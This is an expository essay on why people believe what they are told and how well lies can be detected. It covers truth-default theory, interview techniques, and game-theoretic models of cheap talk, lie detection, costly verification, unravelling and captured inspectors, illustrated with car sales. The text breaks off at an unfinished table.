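### Why people usually believe what they hear

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in his truth-default theory (2014) that low accuracy in detecting lies is usually not a serious handicap, because most people are honest most of the time and a small number of prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. Listeners therefore normally accept what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to deceive, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. A speaker who looks shifty can also prompt suspicion, often wrongly.

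In the laboratory, experimenters ask listeners to judge whether a statement is honest, which prompts them to consider that it might be a lie. Bond and DePaulo report that listeners judged 57% of statements honest, and suspect that people are more trusting in daily life, where nobody asks them to judge.

Because listeners lean towards belief, their accuracy depends on how many speakers lie. If *q* is the share of statements that are lies, then

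share of correct verdicts = 61.3% × (1 − *q*) + 47.6% × *q*

The formula gives 61% accuracy when nobody lies and 48% when everybody does. Levine and colleagues tested this in 2006 by varying the share of honest statements, and accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with that share. The table applies the formula to several settings and compares the listener's accuracy with that of someone who believes everyone.

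| Share of statements that are lies | Listener's correct verdicts | Correct if the listener believes everyone | Chance that a "lie" verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 59% | 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 83% |

By this count, judging speakers individually beats both believing everyone and believing no one only if between 45% and 54% of statements are lies. The calculation assumes that listeners don't become more suspicious where lying is common. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a buyer who stands to lose $5,000 on a crashed car shouldn't do. Even so, the figures help explain how people can be so poor at detecting lies and still hold mostly true beliefs about what others tell them.

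### Getting evidence from an interview

The experiments also leave out the ways people usually discover lies. When researchers asked people how they had found out about a particular lie, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. Bond and DePaulo consider the lack of such information one of the main limitations of the research.

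An interviewer who already has evidence can make a lie easier to detect by asking questions before revealing it. Suppose a car buyer has found a repair invoice for crash damage. If he shows it at once, a dishonest seller can invent a story to fit it. If he first asks about the car's history, an honest seller who knows about the repair will probably mention it, while a seller who wants to hide the crash will probably contradict the invoice. Psychologists call this *strategic use of evidence*.

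Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, trained some police trainees in the technique and had them question mock suspects about a theft. Trained interviewers judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained interviewers. With only 41 interviews in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is far larger than the average gain from training. The method requires real evidence, so a listener who has only the speaker's word can't use it.

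In another technique, the *verifiability approach* of Nahari, Vrij and colleagues, interviewers look for details they could check, such as a card payment or a companion's name. Liars want to give a detailed account but have reason to avoid details that could expose them. Interviewers can therefore treat a shortage of checkable details as a cue to lying, even if they never check any.

Interview methods may explain why the usual experiments find such small differences between liars and honest speakers. Hartwig and Bond note that strategic interviews tend to make these differences larger. Their comparison of interviews with monologues showed no advantage for interviews, but they had too few studies to separate strategic questioning from ordinary questioning.

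### Must a listener monitor the speaker?

Philosophers have drawn on these findings in a dispute about when people are justified in believing what they are told. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues that a listener needs grounds for thinking the particular speaker is trustworthy, meaning sincere and competent on the subject. She says the listener must monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, though this can happen without deliberate effort. Her opponents hold that people are entitled to believe a speaker unless they have a reason for doubt.

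Kourken Michaelian argues in *In Defence of Gullibility* (2010) that Fricker overestimates how well monitoring works. He says that, according to the detection experiments, it is about as reliable as blind trust. Bond and DePaulo's figures show why, if we suppose that 5% of statements are lies. When a listener believes everything, 95% of the statements they accept are honest. Accepting only the statements that seem honest raises this to 95.7%, but the listener then rejects 39% of all honest statements.

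Michaelian agrees with Fricker that a listener needs independent grounds for belief, but denies that monitoring normally supplies them. Because people discover some lies later through other evidence, he is only moderately pessimistic about what we can know from others. Joseph Shieber, in *Against Credibility* (2012), rejects the requirement for independent grounds. He argues that it doesn't fit the evidence about how speakers and listeners deal with each other, so monitoring for credibility cannot be a condition of justified belief.

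Fricker's defenders can reply that the experiments test only a small part of monitoring. Listeners see a stranger for less than a minute, don't know his motives and have nothing to compare his statement with. A car buyer knows that the seller wants his money and may notice that the story doesn't match the service record. The experiments also don't test whether listeners can judge competence, which is half of what Fricker asks them to assess. This reply is fair, but it makes her requirement harder to meet. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions has little to go on except the stranger's manner, and the evidence suggests that manner is a poor guide to honesty. If the traveller is justified in believing the stranger, the more plausible reason is that strangers seldom lie about directions.

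In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues accept that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, but argue that people also protect themselves by keeping track of who has been reliable, considering whether a speaker means well and comparing new claims with what they already believe. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before. Most of this vigilance takes little effort, and people can trust one another widely because they are ready to become more careful when something seems wrong.

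In 2013 Michaelian argued that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes little. Sperber answered that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, since a person caught lying may lose others' trust. If so, listeners who catch only a few lies could still prevent many more. The detection experiments can't settle this, because the experimenter tells each volunteer whether to lie and so removes the choice that vigilance might affect.

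## How speakers respond when lies are sometimes caught

Outside the laboratory, speakers choose whether to lie, and their choice may depend on how likely the listener is to catch them. Game theorists study such choices by looking for an *equilibrium*, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

### Talk that costs nothing

A message is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the speaker knows a fact and the listener chooses an action, represented by a number. The speaker prefers a somewhat higher number than the one best for the listener.

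Suppose a car needs between $0 and $1,000 of repairs, with every amount equally likely, and only the mechanic knows the amount. The customer wants to spend exactly what the car needs, while the mechanic wants her to spend $100 more. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the amount they want her to spend and the amount she spends. If she believed exact figures, he would add $100 to each. If she then subtracted $100, he would add $200.

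The listener can still learn something from a vaguer message. Suppose the speaker says "small job" for repairs under $300 and "big job" for anything more, and she spends the average for that group, $150 for a small job and $650 for a big one. If the repair costs $300, he would like her to spend $400. Both amounts are $250 away from that, so he has no preference between the messages. He prefers "small job" for a cheaper repair and "big job" for a more expensive one, so he has no reason to lie.

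The dividing line in this example is $500 minus twice the mechanic's bias. With a bias of $250, it falls to zero, and she can learn nothing from what he says. Buyers also learn nothing from a car seller who wants the highest possible price whatever the car's condition, because if they paid more on hearing "never crashed", every seller would say it.

### How a better detector can lead to more lies

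*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) models a speaker who always wants the listener to act and a listener who wants to act only if the facts are favourable. The listener has a detector that flags each lie with probability *q* and never flags an honest statement. The speaker commits in advance to a reporting policy, which sets how often to lie in each situation, and the listener knows both the policy and *q*.

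For example, a dealer has a large stock of cars, of which one third are sound and two thirds have crashed. A buyer will take a car only if the chance that it is sound is at least one half, so without any report he buys nothing. If she reported every car honestly, she would sell one third of her stock. She can sell two thirds by saying "never crashed" about every sound car and half of the crashed ones, because half of these claims are then true, which is just enough to persuade the buyer.

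Suppose the detector catches a quarter of lies. If the dealer kept to her old policy, 57% of her unflagged claims would be true, which is more assurance than the buyer needs. She can therefore afford to lie more. She lies about two thirds of the crashed cars, and the share of unflagged claims that are true returns to 50%. This table follows from Ederer and Min's formulas:

| Lies the detector catches | Crashed cars she calls sound | Sound cars she calls crashed | Crashed cars she sells, as a share of all cars | Buyer's decisions that are right |
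|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 20% | 80% |

In the first three rows, undetected lies make up one third of all cases. The buyer is right two thirds of the time, as he would be if he never bought anything. The detector catches more lies from row to row, but a flag only leads him not to buy the car, and he wouldn't have bought it without a report either.

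The detector still catches lies at its stated rate, but the dealer has made lies more common among her claims. With no detection, half of her "never crashed" claims are lies. When the detector catches half of her lies, two thirds of those claims are lies. A buyer who applied Bayes' rule with last year's share of lies would trust unflagged claims too much.

Better detection starts to help the buyer only when *q* exceeds a threshold:

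*q̄* = 1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *μ*)]

Here *μ* is the chance beforehand that the car is sound, and *t* is the chance the buyer requires. The formula comes from the case where the dealer lies about every crashed car. The absence of a flag then multiplies the odds that a car is sound by 1/(1 − *q*). At the threshold, this raises the odds from *μ*/(1 − *μ*) to the *t*/(1 − *t*) that the buyer needs. Above the threshold, the dealer cannot offset further improvements in detection by lying more, because she already lies about every crashed car. With *μ* = 1/3 and *t* = 1/2, the threshold is 1/2.

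The threshold is much higher for a cautious listener. If a claim is as likely to be true as false and the listener wants to be 95% sure, *q̄* is 94.7%. This matches the limit calculated earlier with Bayes' rule for a detector without false alarms. There, a detector that caught 90% of lies still made unflagged reports more trustworthy. But if the speaker adjusts her policy, the same detector leaves the listener no better off than having none. Ederer and Min note that a listener should never pay for an improvement that leaves detection below the threshold.

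Above the threshold, the dealer also describes some sound cars as "crashed". If the detector flags the lie, the buyer knows the car is sound and buys it. If the detector misses it, "crashed" is ambiguous enough that he buys the car anyway. Few real dealers would say their best cars had crashed in the hope that a detector would expose the lie, so this part of the result may reflect the model's simplicity more than how people behave.

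### Commitment and vagueness

The dealer's policy is hard to keep. Once the buyer accepts unflagged claims, the dealer would make more money on each crashed car by lying about it, so she will lie about all of them unless something holds her to her policy. If the detector catches a quarter of lies, only 40% of her unflagged claims would then be true, and the buyer would stop buying.

A speaker's reputation might hold her to a commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) argues that repeated dealings can give a speaker the same advantage as a binding commitment. A private seller with one car to sell has no such reputation. Experiments by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) broadly support the theory's account of why commitment matters, though they tested communication rules, not lie detectors.

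Min and Ederer (2025) find, in a revision of *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, that better lie detection can leave the listener worse off. They had originally written that the listener always gains from it if the speaker cannot commit to a policy at all. In the revised model, the speaker's policy binds her only some of the time. If it binds her one time in three, the share of right decisions by the listener, here a buyer, rises from 67% to 75% as the chance of catching a lie goes from zero to 25%. The share then drops back to 67%, stays there until the chance reaches 50%, and climbs towards 100% after that. With no commitment, their formulas imply that the share falls from 83% to 67% when the chance of catching a lie reaches 50%.

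The buyer's early gain comes from the dealer claiming that undamaged cars have been in a crash and hoping the detector will expose the lie. He trusts her so little that he will buy a car only if the detector flags such a lie. Once detection is good enough for unflagged claims to persuade him again, she goes back to claiming that crashed cars are undamaged, and he loses what he had gained. A real listener shouldn't count on the early gain, since it depends on such odd behaviour.

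Vague language makes matters worse for the buyer. Suppose the dealer can say "it may or may not have crashed", which is never false. She says this about every sound car and half of the crashed ones, and admits that the rest have crashed. She sells two thirds of her stock without lying, so even a perfect lie detector is useless, as it is against a palter. Min and Ederer show that if a car can be in three or more conditions, the dealer can do equally well with precise claims by using some of them only as lies. The buyer then learns nothing new when the detector flags one of those claims.

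Min and Ederer find that the buyer is still no better off with a weak detector that occasionally raises false alarms, though the dealer loses sales. If the detector flags 10% of her honest statements, she sells 60% of her stock instead of 67%.

The buyer gains from evidence about the car that doesn't depend on what the dealer says. Suppose he learns the car's history in a quarter of cases, whether or not she lies. He decides correctly in all of those cases and in two thirds of the others, or 75% overall. The dealer cannot offset this by lying more, because her statement doesn't affect whether he learns the history.

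### Detection when interests partly agree

The dealer wants a sale whatever the condition of the car, while the mechanic wants his customer to spend roughly the right amount, so only the mechanic has a common interest with his listener. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that when speaker and listener have such a common interest, even a weak detector can make complete honesty possible.

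Suppose a detector catches a share *p* of the mechanic's false figures. The customer believes every unflagged figure and reacts drastically to a flagged one. If the false figure was $500 or more she spends nothing, and if it was less she spends the full $1,000. A lie is then a gamble between two amounts at least $500 apart. With squared losses, the mechanic's expected loss from the gamble is at least its variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) × 500² or more. Telling the truth costs him 100², because she spends $100 less than he would like. Honesty is therefore at least as good for him if

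*p*(1 − *p*) × 500² ≥ 100²

This holds when the detector catches between 4.2% and 95.8% of lies. Balbuzanov finds that a different set of reactions can raise the upper limit to 98.4%. If the mechanic's bias is more than $250, complete honesty is impossible with any imperfect detector.

The upper limit exists because a mechanic who is almost certain to be caught can lie to trigger the customer's reaction to a detected lie. If a car needs $900 of repairs and he wants her to spend $1,000, he can name an absurdly low figure and expect the detector to flag it. Allowing vague statements removes this limit, so vagueness helps the customer here, although it ruined detection for the car buyer.

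Complete honesty is one possible equilibrium of Balbuzanov's game, but the vague "small job" and "big job" messages can also be an equilibrium. The honest one depends on the mechanic expecting an extreme reaction if he lies, though in that equilibrium he never does. If the customer would really respond to a suspicious bill by getting a second opinion, that might not be enough to deter the mechanic from lying.

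Detection can also reduce lying when the two sides have no common interest. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018) study speakers who want the listener to take the highest possible action and cannot commit to a policy. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes the equilibrium of their model. In a simple case, private sellers have cars worth between $0 and $10,000, with every value equally likely. Buyers pay what they think a car is worth, and a detector catches half of all lies.

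Sellers of cars worth less than $4,000 then lie and claim more than $6,000. Two honest sellers make such claims for every liar who goes undetected. The honest sellers' cars are worth $8,000 on average and the liars' $2,000, so buyers pay $6,000 when they detect no lie. When buyers catch a liar, they know only that the car is worth less than $4,000, so they pay $2,000, the average for such cars. A lie therefore brings in $4,000 on average, and anyone with a better car does at least as well by telling the truth. Buyers believe claims between $4,000 and $6,000 because no liar makes them.

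As the chance of catching a lie rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, the share of sellers who lie falls from 47% to 40% to 25%. The owner of a $5,000 car stays honest because buyers would assume his car was a wreck if they caught him lying. Because some sellers still lie, honest owners of the best cars get only $6,000 each.

Ederer and Min consider commitment the largest difference between their model and this one. Their dealer chooses a policy that is profitable across her whole stock, while each private seller considers only his own car. To predict the effect of a better detector, a listener therefore needs to know whether he faces one speaker with a known long-run policy or many who each decide for themselves.

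### Bluffing

Holm (2004), *Detection Biases in Bluffing*, studies a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The speaker sees whether a card is red or blue and names a colour, and the listener wins if she guesses correctly whether the statement is true. If the listener has no way to detect lies, neither player can do better than winning half the time.

If the listener spots a share *π* of lies and never mistakes an honest statement for a lie, the speaker lies with probability 1/(2 − *π*). At *π* = 0.5 he lies two thirds of the time, and at *π* = 0.9 he lies 91% of the time. The lack of a signal now suggests honesty, so if he told the truth half the time, she would win by believing every statement without a signal. He lies more often to make such statements uninformative again.

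The listener's chance of winning is also 1/(2 − *π*), so she gains from better detection even though the speaker lies more. In the bluffing game, each lie she spots turns an even bet into a certain win. The car buyer gained nothing from a weak detector because a flag only led him to do what he would have done anyway.

Holm points out that the speaker's belief in a lie detector matters more than whether it works. In his example, an army captures an enemy officer, convinces him that it has an excellent lie detector, and asks him which of two towns his side will attack. He should usually lie, so his captors should defend the town he doesn't name. If he sees through the trick, he can tell the truth and mislead them.

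### Speakers who dislike lying

Lying has drawbacks for some speakers even if nobody catches them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists possible reasons, including the effort of falsifying accounts and a dislike of lying. It assumes that these drawbacks grow as a lie gets further from the truth.

In one model, almost every speaker exaggerates. Suppose car sellers usually overstate the value of their cars and buyers know it. If a seller truthfully says his car is worth $5,000, buyers will assume it is worth less, so he exaggerates too, even though he dislikes doing so. Buyers can still work out the true value of most cheap cars from these false claims. They learn less about the best cars, because their sellers have no room to exaggerate further and all make similar claims at the top of the scale. A perfect lie detector would flag nearly every seller, so buyers would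 learn little from it.

As speakers lose more by lying, they come close to telling the truth. When they lose very little, most of them make the same highest claims, and the listener learns little. Kartik compares this to the way analysts at brokerage firms tend to inflate recommendations for companies their firm does business with.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people are reluctant to lie. Kartik notes that experiments often find "overcommunication", in which speakers reveal more than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, as summarised in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, kept the speaker's gain from a lie fixed. People lied less when the listener stood to lose more from the lie, and also when the listener was more credulous. The second finding suggests that obvious distrust may make some people more willing to lie, which counts against the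 idea that vigilance keeps speakers honest.

### When the listener has to pay to check

So far the detector has worked automatically, but often the listener must decide whether a check is worth the money, and the speaker knows this. The earlier buyer, for example, can pay $100 for an inspection and would lose $5,000 on a crashed car, so an inspection is worth its price if more than 2% of "never crashed" claims are lies.

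Suppose also that sellers pay a large enough penalty for a proven lie. If more than 2% of claims were lies, every buyer would inspect and lying would become unprofitable. If fewer were lies, nobody would inspect and every seller with a crashed car would lie. The market therefore settles at 2%, with buyers inspecting some cars at random. A buyer expects to lose $100 whether or not he inspects, so he benefits only from the threat of inspection, which keeps lies down to 2%.

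Sadakane and Tam find a similar result without an outside penalty. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, speakers with the best facts make precise, true claims, and speakers with the worst facts imitate them. The listener checks these claims at random. Speakers in the middle make a vague but true claim, which she never checks. The cost of checking exactly equals the value of what she learns from it, so her whole gain comes from discouraging the middle group from lying.

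In their model, a listener also does better to check a speaker's claim than to discover the facts directly. A check that shows only that the claim is a lie leaves the speaker looking as bad as the average liar. If an inspection revealed the facts, a caught speaker would do no worse than if he had been honest, so he would have nothing to lose by lying. This holds only when nobody otherwise punishes lies and the listener must choose whether to inspect. The car buyer who learns a car's history a quarter of the time, whatever the dealer says, still gains.

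In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025), the speaker doesn't know how easily the listener can check the report. Listeners who can check easily do so, and on average listeners gain more from what they learn than they give up to check. Some lying remains even when checking takes almost no effort and almost every listener does it. If lying disappeared, listeners would have no reason to check, and speakers with unfavorable facts would start lying again. A listener who stops checking after seeing no lies for a long time may therefore bring lying back.

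### How large a penalty must be

A listener may be able to punish speakers, for example with a fine or by refusing to deal with them again. Suppose an undetected lie gains the speaker *G*, and every flagged report, honest or not, costs him *L*. Write *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. An honest speaker expects −*fL*, while a liar expects (1 − *h*)*G* − *hL*. Honesty pays if

(*h* − *f*)*L* ≥ (1 − *h*)*G*

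The smallest penalty that deters lying is therefore *G*(1 − *h*)/(*h* − *f*). When people judge strangers, *h* averages 47.55% and *f* averages 38.66%, so the penalty must be at least 5.9 times the gain. Rounding the rates to 47% and 39% raises this to 6.6 times, because the result is sensitive to small changes when the two rates are so close.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters lying | Expected penalty for an honest speaker |
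|---|---|---|---|
| 47.55% | 38.66% | 5.9 *G* | 2.3 *G* |
| 80% | 10% | 0.29 *G* | 0.03 *G* |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.1 *G* | 0.009 *G* |

If a seller gains $3,000 by lying about a crash, a buyer relying on his own judgment would need a penalty of about $17,700 to deter the lie. He would wrongly penalize 39% of honest sellers, so each honest seller would expect to lose about $6,800 by telling the truth. Most honest sellers would do better to keep quiet or sell elsewhere.

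The last row might describe a rare but careful audit. It misses nine lies in ten and needs a larger penalty than human judgment does to deter lying, but the expected penalty for honest speakers is almost zero. At the deterrent level, that expected penalty is (1 − *h*)*G*/(*LR* − 1), where *LR* is the likelihood ratio of a flag. When a detector triggers punishment, avoiding false alarms can matter more than catching most lies.

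The buyer can also treat a flag as a reason to inspect, and penalise the seller only if the inspection proves his report false. If inspections never err, a penalty of 1.1 times the gain from lying is enough to deter it at the human hit rate. The 39% of honest sellers who are flagged would still have to undergo an inspection, but they would pay no penalty.

Penalizing false claims works only if evidence exists that would settle the claim. It may also punish honest errors, since an inspection that finds crash damage doesn't show whether the seller knew about it. A seller who fears a penalty for being mistaken may refuse to say anything about the car's history, and the buyer would lose some honest information as well.

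When people deal with each other repeatedly, the penalty for lying may be lost business. Lukyanov (2025) models a relationship in which the listener sometimes inspects, and a lie that is caught either ends the relationship or starts a temporary punishment. A temporary punishment can support the same pattern of inspection and lying as a permanent break, so the listener does not have to give up a useful source permanently.

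Evidence from politics is mixed. Shaver cites two studies, by Nyhan and Reifler (2015) and Lim (2018), that found fact-checking made politicians more careful. Ederer and Min cite Donald Trump as a counterexample, because his rate of false claims rose during his first presidency despite more fact-checking. One politician's record can't show that the checking caused the rise. Nyhan and colleagues (2020) found that fact-checks barely changed how voters rated candidates. If that is typical, the penalty for a false claim may be too small to deter a politician who cares mainly about votes.

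All these calculations treat the hit rate as fixed, but speakers can often lower it. Balbuzanov mentions poker players who practise a blank expression and wear hats and dark glasses to hide their reactions. A car seller who learns that buyers distrust hesitation can rehearse his answers. If the hit rate for human judges fell from 47.55% to 42% while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the penalty needed to deter lying would rise from 5.9 to about 17 times the gain. If the hit rate fell to the false-alarm rate, no penalty would deter lying.

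## Claims that could be checked and claims that have been

A car seller can learn to lie without hesitating, but he cannot remove a crash from the accident register. A register entry is *hard evidence*, which a speaker can show or withhold but cannot forge. If the seller withholds it, the buyer has to decide what his silence means.

### What a buyer can infer from silence

Suppose cars come in four equally common qualities, numbered 1 to 4, and each car is worth its quality number in thousands of dollars. Each seller knows his car's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth.

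If nobody proved anything, every car would sell for the average, $2,500. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 cars can get more by proving their cars' quality, so they do. The remaining cars are then worth $1,500 on average, which gives sellers of quality 2 cars a reason to prove theirs too. Only quality 1 cars are left, so buyers pay $1,000 for any car without proof. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

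Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman may be as vague as he likes as long as he tells the truth, but vagueness doesn't help him. If he says that a car is "at least quality 2", the buyer assumes it is exactly quality 2, because the seller of a better car would have said more.

The result doesn't depend on there being four qualities. A seller who can prove his car's exact value never has to accept less. Buyers who judge correctly on average pay, on average, what the cars are worth, so no seller can get more than his car's value either.

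This reasoning requires the buyer to know that the seller has proof. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify each fact about the product and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Real buyers can seldom verify that statement.

### Sellers who have no proof

Suppose instead that only half the sellers of each quality have proof, perhaps because the rest lost their paperwork, and that buyers can't tell who has it. Of 800 cars, 400 have no proof, 100 of each quality. Among the other 400, the sellers of quality 3 and 4 show their proof, while the 200 sellers of quality 1 and 2 hide theirs. The average value of the 600 unproved cars, in thousands of dollars, is

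[100 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 100 × (1 + 2)] / 600 = 2.17

At about $2,170, a seller of quality 2 is better off silent and a seller of quality 3 is better off with proof, so nobody wants to change. One unproved car in three has a seller who is hiding something, and the buyer cannot tell which. The same calculation for other shares of sellers gives this table:

| Sellers who have proof | Those with proof who stay silent | Price of an unproved car |
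|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $2,500 |
| 25% | Quality 1 and 2 | $2,360 |
| 50% | Quality 1 and 2 | $2,170 |
| 80% | Quality 1 | $1,750 |
| 90% | Quality 1 | $1,460 |
| 100% | Quality 1 | $1,000 |

As more sellers have proof, not showing any becomes stronger evidence of a bad car, and an honest seller who has lost his papers gets a lower price. When 90% of sellers have proof, the owner of a quality 4 car without it gets $1,460, little more than a third of what the car is worth.

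Unravelling can also stop early if proof costs money. Suppose a certificate costs $600, so the seller of a quality 2 car would keep $1,400 after paying for one. If buyers expect unproved cars to be a mixture of quality 1 and 2, they pay $1,500, the seller doesn't buy the certificate, and the buyers' expectation is correct. Their expectation is also correct if they expect every unproved car to be quality 1, because they then pay only $1,000 and the seller buys the certificate. If a certificate costs $1,600, it is possible that nobody buys one, because unproved cars then sell for $2,500 and even the owner of the best car would keep only $2,400 after proving its quality.

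Bertomeu sets out general conditions for unravelling when reporting has a cost, and shows that unravelling is equivalent to the breakdown of a market for "lemons", or bad cars. In a lemons market, buyers can't judge quality, so they offer an average price. The owners of the best cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average. In unravelling, the owners of the best cars prove their cars' quality, so they leave the pool of unproved cars but stay in the market.

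Some speakers stay silent because proof would expose a secret. A satellite tracker's log could prove a car was never in a crash, but it would also show everywhere the owner has driven it. An honest owner might prefer to sell for less. Proof can also weaken a person's bargaining position. A buyer who proved he could afford $4,000 might well have to pay it.

Even a seller who shows hard evidence may have selected it. In a second model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer has time to read only some of the seller's data. If the seller has ten inspection results for a car and the buyer will read three, the seller shows him the best three. A buyer who knows there are ten can infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three. If he doesn't know how many inspections the seller paid for, he can't infer this, and three true results may give him a false impression of the car.

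### What the parties know and what a court can establish

A mechanic and his customer may both know that he did a careless job, though she cannot prove it to a judge. Economists would call his carelessness *observable* to the two of them but not *verifiable* by a court. Oliver Hart and John Moore used this distinction in 1988 to study why contracts leave so much out. A customer gains little by writing "careful work" into a contract if no court can tell whether the work was careful.

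Lind and Nyström (2007), in *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, argue that nothing is unverifiable in principle. Other economists had given the example of a university that can more or less observe how hard its teachers work but cannot verify it. Lind and Nyström imagine a professor who hires two people to teach the same course and concludes that one worked much harder. He must have based this on some evidence, perhaps that one teacher updated the handouts and asked colleagues for advice, while the other copied an exam from another university's website and drew complaints about being unprepared. A court could look at the same handouts and hear the same colleagues. If the professor had expected a dispute, he could also have kept computer logs of the teachers' preparation.

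They support this with an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. People learn a word like "effort" by connecting it with things others can also observe, such as a child trying again after failing. If no possible evidence could bear on whether someone had made an effort, nobody could have learned what the word means.

Davidson's argument shows at most that evidence about effort is generally possible, not that a particular afternoon's work left any trace. Lind and Nyström accept that a claim can be hard to verify in practice, but say this depends largely on what the parties arranged beforehand. Some Swedish construction firms photograph equipment as they install it, because other materials will soon cover it. In one scheme in a developing country, a teacher had to photograph himself with his students each day to get paid.

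Parties may have good reasons not to arrange such evidence. It costs money, people dislike being watched, and a craftsman may not want a camera to record techniques that others could copy. Two firms that have traded for years may rely on each other's reputation instead. A lack of evidence isn't necessarily suspicious, although a buyer might be suspicious of a seller who throws away every invoice.

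Lind and Nyström also draw on legal scholars who treat verifiability as a matter of degree. A civil court decides which side's account is more probable, so evidence can help without being conclusive.

"Verifiable" is also ambiguous about whether the court has to exist. *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts* (Dimitri, 2018) defines a claim as verifiable if there could be a court able to reach the right conclusion and justify it. Dimitri notes that economists usually also require that such a court is actually available. By his definition, an employee's effort is verifiable if some monitoring device could record it, no matter how expensive the device is and even if nobody has installed one. The court must also be at least as good as the parties at interpreting the evidence. For example, if it is told that the streets were wet and that there was thunder and some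 sunlight, it should conclude that it rained, and it should not give the sunlight as its reason.

A seller who says his car has never crashed and "any mechanic could confirm this" is claiming only that his statement could be checked. The remark about the mechanic is evidence of honesty if liars are less willing to make it. But a liar risks little by making it if buyers rarely hire a mechanic. Suppose every honest seller makes the remark and so do 80% of liars. It then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favour of honesty. An inspection that passes 95% of sound cars and 5% of crashed ones would have a ratio of 19.

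### Who will bring the evidence

Courts act on the evidence that the parties present, so a document can settle a dispute only if someone chooses to produce it. Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, conclude that what a court can verify depends on the parties' incentives to present evidence.

Bull and Watson's main example is a debt. A debtor who has paid can produce a receipt or a cancelled cheque, and a creditor can produce a notice from the bank if the debtor's cheque bounced. Either can also find a friend to testify, whether or not the debt was paid. Bull and Watson call such testimony "cheap", and a court should not change its mind because of it.

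Who holds the document also matters. Suppose a contract obliges a car seller to refund $1,000 if the car has crashed, and the only evidence of a crash is a repair invoice in his desk. He won't show it, so the clause is useless. The clause works if the garage gives the buyer a copy. It also works if sound cars come with a certificate that crashed cars can't get, and the contract requires a refund unless the seller produces one. Bull and Watson prove more generally that a contract can leave someone better off in situation A than in situation B only if he holds evidence that exists in A but not in B, or the other side holds evidence that exists in B but not in A.

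Courts sometimes draw conclusions from missing evidence. In *State v. Simons* (1845), the state accused a man of selling spirits without a licence but offered no evidence that he lacked one. The court held that his failure to show a licence was enough. Unravelling relies on the same reasoning, which is stronger when fewer innocent people would also have nothing to show. If every unlicensed seller and 1% of licensed ones fail to produce a licence, the failure has a likelihood ratio of 100. If half of the licensed sellers have lost theirs, the ratio is only 2.

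The listener also has to know that the evidence is as reliable as people claim. In *What Info Is Verifiable?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks how anyone can verify a claim that something is verifiable. People tend to treat a fact as verifiable when many sources confidently give the same answer. Sometimes the sources agree because each one looked and reported what it found. But a totalitarian regime may insist that it is fair and kind and that anyone can verify this, and its citizens will agree because they would suffer for saying anything else.

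Hanson offers no general answer. But in this example, the citizens would have praised the regime either way, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A buyer can similarly ask whether a seller's favourite inspector has ever failed a car. Better still, he could send her a car that he knows has crashed.

### What a credible check requires

A buyer who relies on someone else's inspection needs several things to be true, and a failure in any one of them can make a "pass" worthless:

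| Requirement | How a car inspection can fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| Access | The seller won't let the inspector put the car on a lift or see its service record |
| Competence | The inspector can't recognise a well-repaired frame |
| Independence | The inspector will lose work if the car fails |
| The right object | The inspector examines a different car, or the seller swaps parts afterwards |
| An unaltered result | The seller shows the buyer only the favourable page of the report |

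If each requirement had a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all five would be 59%. The buyer can confirm some of them himself by comparing the chassis number on the report with the one on the car, and by telephoning the inspector to ask what she wrote. The inspector's independence from the seller is harder to confirm, because an inspector who depends on the seller has good reason to hide it.

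An inspector's verdict is also a report, and like the seller's, it can be a lie, an honest error, bullshit or a palter. Hiring an inspector helps the buyer only if he has better reason to believe her than to believe the seller.

### When the checker may be captured

Suppose the inspector has a chance *c* of being *captured*, meaning she says "pass" whatever she finds. Otherwise she reports her test result honestly. If the test is perfect, every sound car passes, and a crashed car passes only when the inspector is captured. A "pass" is then 1/*c* times as likely for a sound car as for a crashed one.

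Now let the test miss a share *m* of crashed cars and wrongly fail a share *f* of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a "pass", in favour of the car being sound, becomes

[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

The top is never more than 1 and the bottom never less than *c*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, however accurate the test. This table shows the effect when the car is equally likely to be sound or crashed beforehand, and neither test ever fails a sound car:

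| Chance that the inspector is captured | Ratio with a perfect test | Ratio with a test that misses 5% | Chance the car is sound after a "pass", perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
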